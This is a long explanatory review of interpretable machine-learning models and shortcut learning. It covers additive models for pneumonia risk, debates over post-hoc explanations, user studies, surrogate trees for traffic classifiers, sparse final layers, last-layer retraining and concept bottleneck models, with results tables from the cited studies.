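log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is an optional term for a pair of features, which people can view as a heatmap. If the baseline risk is 10%, an asthma term of −0.7 roughly halves a patient's predicted odds of death and lowers the predicted risk to about 5%. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions overall.

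| Model | AUC on pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.857 |

The additive model had learned the asthma shortcut too, and its graph showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. Other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering it as well, which people on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

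*GAM Changer* (2021) reports that an implausible pattern in an additive model of pneumonia risk was also present in a random forest and in boosted trees with similar AUCs, where it was harder to detect. This supports the view that unreadable models learn the same patterns. In these cases, readability gave people a better chance of noticing a misleading pattern but did not reduce the model's reliance on it.

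### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

The pneumonia project gave up some accuracy for a model that people could read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this sacrifice is often unnecessary when the data consist of meaningful columns. In one of Rudin's examples, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to much more useful changes than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

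Rudin also objects to the usual alternative of explaining a complex model afterwards with a simpler one. If the explanation were completely faithful, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even one that agrees almost always may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

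The same mistake could mislead someone looking for a shortcut. Suppose a black-box model predicts fractures from the scanner, and the hospital's records include a department column that always matches the scanner. An explanation based only on the department would reproduce the model's predictions perfectly, and an analyst who trusted it would remove the wrong column.

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) question whether readable models should replace complex ones. They point out that readable models may be less accurate, and that people can instead add an explanation to whichever model performs best. They concede that such an explanation differs from how the model works, and propose letting users ask questions about it until they are satisfied.

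Which side is right about accuracy depends on the data. The pneumonia results support Rudin's view, because the additive models matched or beat the random forest and boosted trees. On photographs and some network traffic, deep networks are much more accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into these models without losing accuracy.

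Equal accuracy on ordinary test data also doesn't show whether models use shortcuts, and people can find shortcuts in models that they cannot read. Researchers used heatmaps to find that one model relied on the source tag in horse photographs, and a matched test set to find that the hip-fracture model relied on shortcuts. Rudin's argument therefore depends partly on whether people who can read a model notice and correct its faults.

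### How to edit an additive model

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues built a tool that lets people change an additive model by redrawing its curves. They worked with a physician to use it on the pneumonia model.

They first saw in the curve for age that predicted risk rose through old age but plunged after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. There were few patients in that range, and although people who live that long may be unusually resilient, the physicians did not want to deny them care without strong evidence. So they changed the curve to give patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. When they retested the model on 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 of them and added two errors, both survivors whom the model now classed as likely to die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women,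 who live longer on average.

They deleted the asthma term, so having asthma no longer changed the prediction. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because asthmatic patients may need a higher predicted risk than others.

Retesting on ordinary data can make a good edit look harmful. In the twenty-patient example, removing the scanner makes the model worse at the original hospital and better at the new one, so an editor who tested it only at the original hospital would undo the change. ShortcutCatcher, the automatic method for network traffic, avoids this by using labelled data from the new conditions. For asthma, collecting such data would mean withholding care from asthmatic patients, so the decision to edit the model has to rest on medical knowledge.

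People with relevant experience can also disagree about an edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, who had all built additive models at work, to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. One curve showed that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised those applicants' scores anyway, one to make the curve move in one direction and the other to avoid penalising people without debt. Another left the trend alone, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. The participants liked the tool, but the study did not measure whether their edits made the model more accurate in new conditions.

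### When a deleted shortcut comes back

Deleting a term may not remove a shortcut if another column carries the same information. Suppose a hospital records asthma history and inhaler use, and every patient with one has the other. In the training data, 5% of these patients die, because they receive intensive care, and 10% of the others do, a difference in log-odds of −0.75. Suppose the fitting method divides this difference evenly between the two columns.

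| What the analyst does | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Predicted risk for an asthmatic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.37 | −0.37 | 5.0% |
| Sets the asthma term to zero | 0 | −0.37 | 7.1% |
| Deletes the asthma column and refits the model | None | −0.75 | 5.0% |
| Sets both terms to zero | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

Setting one term to zero removes only part of the effect. Refitting the model without the asthma column restores the full effect, because the inhaler column then accounts for the whole difference in deaths. The refitted model makes the same predictions as the original, but it has no asthma term where a reader could notice the problem.

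After the asthma column is removed, a column that only partly matches it, such as inhaler use, can still lower the predicted risk for some asthmatic patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and that 80 of them and 45 of the other 900 use an inhaler. If the death rate is 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others, whether or not they use an inhaler, the rate among inhaler users is (80 × 5% + 45 × 10%) / 125 = 6.8%. A model refitted with only the inhaler column would give an asthmatic patient who uses an inhaler a risk of 6.8%, still well below the 10% for patients without asthma.

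A reader can miss a shortcut even in a short model. A penalty that favours few terms may put all the weight on the inhaler and none on asthma, so no asthma term appears in the model. The real pneumonia data may pose a similar problem, since chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk and could partly stand in for asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature and retraining can change the remaining curves.

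An editor can reduce this risk by looking for related columns first and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Wang and colleagues' tool helps find them by comparing the patients an edit affects with all patients and ranking features by how much the two groups differ. In the inhaler example, every affected patient uses an inhaler but few others do, so the inhaler column would be near the top of the list.

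Weld and Bansal suggest adding the missing information as another remedy. The asthma term was misleading because the data had no column for the care asthmatic patients received. If the hospital added a column for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a retrained model would probably show asthma by itself raising the risk. This works only if the new column captures most of the difference in care and is available when the model makes its prediction.

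### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

The pneumonia researchers knew medicine and examined the model closely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether ordinary users benefit from seeing how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

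The simplest version of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This worked for typical apartments but failed for an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula doesn't account for how unusual three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom apartment.

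The table shows how much closer people stayed to this mistaken price when they could see the formula. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Extra closeness to the mistaken price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
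| 4, no warning | 397 | New York prices | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | 0.00 (not significant) |

Seeing the model's formula made people slightly worse at correcting its mistake. In the first experiment, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's price than those of people who had not seen the formula. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, but this did not help them recognise a bad prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, which would explain why a warning removed the difference.

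These results are strong evidence against assuming that a visible formula protects its users from the model's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about whether people can find faults by auditing the formula, because the participants judged one apartment at a time and nobody asked them to look for faults. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a model they could not read.

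Data scientists are closer to the people who would carry out such an audit. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to study how they used two tools to uncover common problems in building and evaluating models. One tool displays additive models like the one for pneumonia, and the other, SHAP, explains the predictions of any model. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Technical training evidently doesn't ensure that people read an additive model critically.

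### Explanations of networks that nobody can read

Readable models would have less of an advantage if explanations of deep networks reliably revealed unknown shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do by planting shortcuts in images, such as a hospital tag on the hand radiographs of young children. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class paired with it.

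They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find any on their own. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Model with shortcut, not told | Sound model, told | Model with shortcut, told |
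|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A good explanation should lower the rating of the model with the shortcut without changing the rating of the sound one. Among people who did not know about the shortcuts, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by one point, to the middle of the scale, so they doubted the model but did not reject it. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw the concept scores rejected it. The ratings were also noisy, since people who knew about the shortcuts but saw no explanation rated the sound model lower than the faulty one.

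Heatmaps also highlighted the planted tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap matched the tag's location, where 1 is a perfect match. On the dog photographs, the four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. A reader who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude that a network relied on it when it did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

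*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective. Overall, the evidence supports Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test a readable model, so their study does not show that people would have found the same shortcuts by reading one.

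### Reading a tree and editing it

A more recent experiment, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), compared reading small decision trees with editing them. The trees described how a neural network predicted income, house prices or heart disease. Before each task, the 43 participants, recruited through a university, learned a guideline rule from one part of the data. The researchers had trained the network on a different part, so its behavior conflicted with the rule. One group could only read the tree. A second could rewrite it, which changed the network too, and a third could also ask for automatic suggestions.

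| Group | Accuracy on data like the network's training data | Accuracy on data that fit the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing by hand lowered performance by 19 percentage points on the network's original kind of data and raised it by 22 on the other kind. The gains on the guideline data were large, at 0.80 and 1.03 standard deviations for the two editing groups, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Because participants knew the guideline in advance, the study suggests that people can put knowledge they already have into a model, but it doesn't test whether they can discover an unknown shortcut.

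The tree was surprisingly hard to read. With it in view, the read-only group predicted the network's decisions correctly in 62% to 77% of cases, depending on the task, although following the tree would have given the right answer about 97% of the time. People who had edited their trees by hand were right in 88% to 93% of cases, probably in part because they had written the rules themselves.

### When inspection is likely to work

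To find shortcuts by reading a model, someone has to be able to check all of it, so the model has to be small enough. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a physician can go through one by one. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. For that model, they examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. That can explain an individual prediction, but it could easily miss a shortcut that affects other patients.

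Including pairs of features gives people more to inspect. An additive model with pairs could represent the shortcut in the hospital with two scanning rooms, and its heatmap of room against shift would make the pattern obvious. But the pneumonia model's 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, and the model remained readable partly because it kept only ten of them.

The reader also needs to know what the features mean. A physician knows what asthma is and how it should affect the risk. The hip-fracture classifier doesn't meet this condition, because its ten weights apply to summaries of a network's output. A test on a TCP checksum partly meets it, because a network engineer knows what a checksum is but might not guess that faulty recordings had turned it into a label for each flow.

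Even when a model has few terms and familiar features, people reading it must know which links between features and outcomes are implausible. Asthma stood out because the model associated it with lower risk. The jump in predicted risk at age 86 was harder to judge, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected a change in how doctors treat older patients or an error in the model.

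A shortcut is even harder to catch when its effect looks plausible. In the twenty-patient example, an additive model would show that scanner A raises the predicted risk of a fracture. A radiologist might find this reasonable, since scanner A serves the emergency department, where fractures are common. To recognise the shortcut, the radiologist would also have to know that the next hospital uses its scanners differently, which the model doesn't show.

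## Can an interpretable part be added to a deep network to reduce its reliance on shortcuts?

Photographs and raw packets lack the familiar columns that made the pneumonia model readable, so some researchers keep the deep network and add a part that people can read, such as a tree that imitates the network, a final layer with few weights, or a middle layer of named concepts. These additions have often made shortcuts easier to find. The designs that also reduced reliance on them gave the model extra information, such as labels for the concepts, feedback from people, or data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

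### Trees that imitate a network

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that researchers train to imitate a complex one. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, which builds a surrogate decision tree for any traffic classifier:

1. Run the classifier on its training data and record its predictions.
2. Draw a random sample of the data (they suggest 30%) and grow a tree on part of it to predict the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels.
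3. Find the records in the rest of the sample where the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the data again so that they count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Cut that tree down to the few branches that handle the most records.
6. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

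*Fidelity* is how closely the tree's predictions match the classifier's. Trustee measures it with an F1 score from 0 to 1. A tree with a fidelity of 1 can still misclassify traffic, because it copies the classifier's mistakes.

One deep network read the first 784 bytes of each session and separated VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly. Trustee imitated it with a tree of only three tests, each on a single byte, with a fidelity of 1. The top test was whether byte 49 was at most 17. This test relied on a difference in the recordings that was unrelated to how VPNs work. The researchers found that the non-VPN recordings included an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. As a result, byte 49 was a protocol code (6 or 17) in most VPN samples and part of a device's hardware address, usually a larger number, in the others.

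To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to imitate non-VPN traffic. The tree's rules would misclassify all of these samples, but the network's score did not change.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the first 128 bytes reduced the network's performance to roughly chance, so the tree had led the researchers to the right kind of shortcut. But the network could do without those three bytes, because the headers contained many other clues to the same answer. So Rudin's warning that an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features applies even at perfect fidelity, because fidelity describes only the data it is measured on.

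In another case, a random forest detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak data from its memory. The tree's top test was whether the server had sent a very large packet. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks with packets of similar size but, unlike the original attackers, closed each connection promptly. The forest missed all 1,000, although the tree's top test would probably have caught them.

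Trustee also found a shortcut in a classifier with 4,480 inputs, each a single bit of a packet. The tree relied on the time-to-live field, which limits how many times routers can forward a packet. In the training data, harmless traffic came from inside the network and attacks came from outside, so this field separated them. When the researchers removed the field and other prominent inputs and retrained the model, it still had an F1 of 0.990 using only bits from one part of the TCP header.

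A surrogate can show that a network relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't change the network. Replacing the network with the surrogate tree would not help either, because the tree has copied the shortcut.

Someone has to act on the shortcuts that the trees reveal, as *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) illustrates. Trustee's trees for four models all began with the same tests on time-to-live, because nearly all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same value. In the next round, the trees revealed another shortcut, based on the initial TCP window size. The researchers removed it by changing how they collected the data, and the trees then showed no obvious shortcuts.

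### Final layers with few weights

Most deep classifiers end with a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers hⱼ(x), called deep features, and the final layer gives each class k a score:

scoreₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ hⱼ(x)

Here bₖ is a constant and wₖⱼ is the weight of feature j for class k. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 deep features and 1,000 classes, so its final layer has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features unchanged and refitted this layer with a penalty:

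λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ w² + α Σ |w| ]

The |w| term pushes many weights to exactly zero, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two terms. The researchers chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on held-out data. The ImageNet classifier then needed only about 20 to 30 features per class.

| Task | Accuracy, full layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
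|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% |

A person who examines only a few features sees much more of what drives the sparse model than of what drives the full one. With only the ten highest-weighted features per class, the sparse ImageNet model scored 69.8% and the full one 58.5%. Without those ten, the sparse model scored 10.8% and the full one 55.2%.

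The weights are readable, but the features are outputs of a deep network, so people have to interpret them from pictures or words that activate them. In one test, online workers saw pictures of five features that a model used for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for a sparse layer and 36% for a full one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

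Another test checked whether workers could spot spurious links. They saw six photographs that strongly activated the same feature, three from each of two classes. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern and, if so, whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Workers found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, and judged a smaller share of those patterns to be part of the surroundings. This is good evidence that features in the sparse layer are easier to interpret. But nobody knew in advance which features were shortcuts, so the test can't show how many the workers missed.

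Wong and colleagues also examined a language model that others had trained to stop treating words for religions and other groups as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the words associated with *non-toxic* features, so the training had apparently overcorrected. The researchers then added "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse model had correctly called toxic. With the added word, the sparse model called 74.4% of them non-toxic. The full model called 62.2% of them non-toxic, though it may already have been wrong about some before the change. Sparsity made the model's reliance on these words easier to see, but the sparse model was also more sensitive to the added word.

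### Final layers refitted on balanced data

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) also kept the deep features of a network trained as usual and replaced its final layer, but they changed the data used to fit the new layer. They fitted it by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. For example, waterbirds appeared over land as often as over water.

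| Data | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, refitted | Average, ordinary | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The worst-group results are close to those of a leading method that retrains the whole network using group labels for all the training data. Refitting a linear layer can't create new features, so the original networks must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise the birds or hair colours, but their final layers gave too much weight to the shortcut.

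A test with plain grey backgrounds supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photographs, but 94% when grey replaced the backgrounds. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey-background photographs.

These networks had already learned from ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. So the researchers also trained networks from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit and had 0% worst-group accuracy. A logistic regression on their deep features could still classify the harder picture when it was another digit or an item of clothing. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, the regression was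 reliable only if the digit sometimes disagreed with the label in training. A network can therefore rely entirely on a shortcut even though it has learned the core feature, but it may not learn that feature well if the shortcut is much easier and always matches the label.

Refitting only the last layer also has limits when the network has mixed the features together. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. They investigated why in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), using photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For testing, they added patches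 to malignant images.

| Version of an 18-layer network | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Benign, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 37% | 92% |
| Final layer refitted on balanced data | 75% | 51% | 81% |
| Refitted after disconnecting patch features | 77% | 56% | 81% |

Some deep features responded mainly to the patch, and disconnecting them helped a little. Others responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, so no choice of final weights could keep the response to the lesion and remove the response to the patch. The researchers identified these features with heatmaps, which can highlight a tag that a network ignores, so it is uncertain which features belong in each group. The remaining gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch is stronger evidence that the model still relied on the shortcut.

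The refitted layer is no easier to interpret than the original, because it still combines unnamed features. Building the balanced dataset also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Middle layers of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* gives the deep features names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

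A deep network g turns the image x into scores ĉ for concepts such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and a smaller model f predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. People can read and correct the scores. If f is linear or a tree, they can also see how it combines the scores, but they cannot see how g computes them.

Researchers can train g and f separately, or together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is small, the scores can end up measuring something other than the concepts they are named after.

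On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 named attributes, the standard network had an error of 17.5%. The bottleneck had an error of 19.9% with joint training and about 24% when its two parts were trained separately. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the bottlenecks were as accurate as the standard network or slightly better. How much accuracy a bottleneck loses, if any, therefore depends on the task and on how well the concepts cover it.

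Koh and colleagues then planted a shortcut in the training images by pasting each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and they reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error was 62.7% and the bottlenecks' was 48% to 50%. The researchers' explanation is that several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds and is less strongly tied to any one of them.

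This is good evidence that the complete bottleneck system relied less on the background, but an error near 50% is still high. In training, each background was paired with one species, and so with one set of concepts, which means a network could still learn to predict a concept such as black wings from the background. The bottleneck models were also trained on 112 concept labels per species that the standard network did not receive, and the labels alone may explain some of the gain. A network trained on the same labels without a bottleneck had the lowest error on ordinary photographs (16.2%), but Koh and colleagues did not report its result on the shifted ones. They also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

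### Information hidden in concept scores

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called *leakage*. This differs from the data leakage that inflates test scores. Suppose a network scores the concept "fracture line" for the twenty patients, and a tree predicts the diagnosis from that score.

| Scanner | Fracture line | Concept score | Tree's prediction |
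|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | Fracture |
| B | Yes | 0.85 | No fracture |
| A | No | 0.15 | Fracture |
| B | No | 0.05 | No fracture |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept seems perfectly accurate. But the small differences reveal the scanner, and a tree with thresholds at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 can use them to reproduce the scanner rule. The tree is right for 90% of patients, although the best possible rule based on the true concept is right for only 80%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus:

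Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Here Λ is 0.10. The tree's accuracy falls to 50% at a hospital where the scanner is uninformative. Rounding each score to yes or no would make its accuracy 80% at both hospitals.

Leaked information isn't always a shortcut. The score might encode how far a bone has moved, which would be useful anywhere. The network can also learn a shortcut without any surplus accuracy. Because fracture lines are more common among the patients on scanner A, the network might use the scanner to help predict the concept itself.

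One way to look for leakage is to train one tree on the true concepts and another on the predicted scores, then compare the trees. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls this naive, because the trees may use different thresholds at the first split and have little in common below it. Numerical measures can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had almost no leakage because it predicted the label directly from the image, which made its concepts irrelevant to the prediction.

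More recent designs get concepts from a network's features and use an AI model to label them, which avoids much of the manual work. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports better accuracy than earlier designs of this kind, but acknowledges that there is still no systematic way to check whether a network learned each concept as intended or from a spurious cue. Limiting the number of concepts that contribute to a prediction reduces leakage without eliminating it. Even bottlenecks built from random words are far more accurate than chance, so good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts match their names.

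*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree over learned concepts to choose a robot's next action. A vision-language model labels training images with yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a door is open. A small network learns to predict these labels, and the tree tests the predicted scores one at a time. A person can follow the path to each decision and correct it by changing a wrong concept value. But the concept scores come from a layer trained partly to predict the right action, which could encourage leakage in the same way as joint training of a bottleneck. The tree also tests continuous scores against learned thresholds, as in the fracture example. The robot tasks were not designed to test for shortcuts, so the tree's readability is not evidence that it avoids them.

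### Deleting a shortcut concept

If "beach" has a large weight in a bird classifier, a person can see the problem and set the weight to zero. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested how well this works. Six people marked the concepts that seemed spurious in two kinds of bottleneck, one that used patches of training images as concepts and one that used text descriptions. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

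| Treatment | Image patches, Waterbirds | Text concepts, Waterbirds | Text concepts, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Delete them, then retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Delete them, then reweight the data and retrain | 74.2% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Full method, which also alters images | 79.4% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

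Deleting concepts helped the patch model slightly but harmed the text model. The text model had only about 10 to 30 concepts, and the researchers suggest that it had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones, so it had too little left to use after the deletion. Ordinary retraining then restored the shortcut through a different concept. The text model's main concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" before the deletion, and "water" after retraining. The same problem occurred with two columns in the asthma and inhaler example.

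Enouen and Galhotra's reweighting uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. It scores every image on those concepts, then trains a classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, its image receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear against the matching background. Waterbirds over water make up 47.5% of the real data and would make up 25% after shuffling, so each image gets a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.5. Waterbirds over land make up 2.5% of the real data, so each image gets a weight of 10. The model then learns from weighted data in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

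The full method roughly doubled the text model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, without anyone labelling the background of each image. But the result varied between debugging sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The participants also knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and words like "beach" are easy to recognise as irrelevant to a bird's type.

Other recent tests on Waterbirds also show that a bottleneck can depend heavily on backgrounds. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), removing the weights of background concepts from a linear bottleneck without retraining reduced its accuracy to zero in two groups. Retraining it with only bird concepts raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points in each of the two worst groups and by 4 points overall. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), hiding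 the background of test images from a trained model raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% and barely changed average accuracy.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

A model can lose accuracy because it has fewer features to work with, or because it has stopped using a shortcut that still works on most of the test data. Wong and colleagues' sparse layers are an example of the first. For the language model that reacted to "christianity", sparsity lowered accuracy on toxic comments from 91.6% to 87.6% without making the model less sensitive to that word. Some of the discarded features were probably useful everywhere, so this kind of loss would probably persist in new conditions.

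Kirichenko and colleagues' results with refitted layers mainly show that giving up a shortcut can lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 3.9 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 18. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually matches the bird, so a model that ignores the background is at a disadvantage. Such a model would have an advantage if mismatched backgrounds were common.

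In these experiments, readability and robustness varied largely independently. Sparsity made the layer more readable but not more robust, and refitting did the reverse. A method can still pursue both. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a penalty that pushes weights to zero, but they applied it to balanced data, where a shortcut is of little use for prediction and the penalty can help remove it. On the original data, the same penalty would tend to keep the shortcut because it predicts so well.

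Readability can improve robustness when people use it to decide how to change the data, as Enouen and Galhotra's participants did. It can also reduce robustness if the list of concepts is too short. For example, a bottleneck without a concept for bill shape may rely on "lake" instead.
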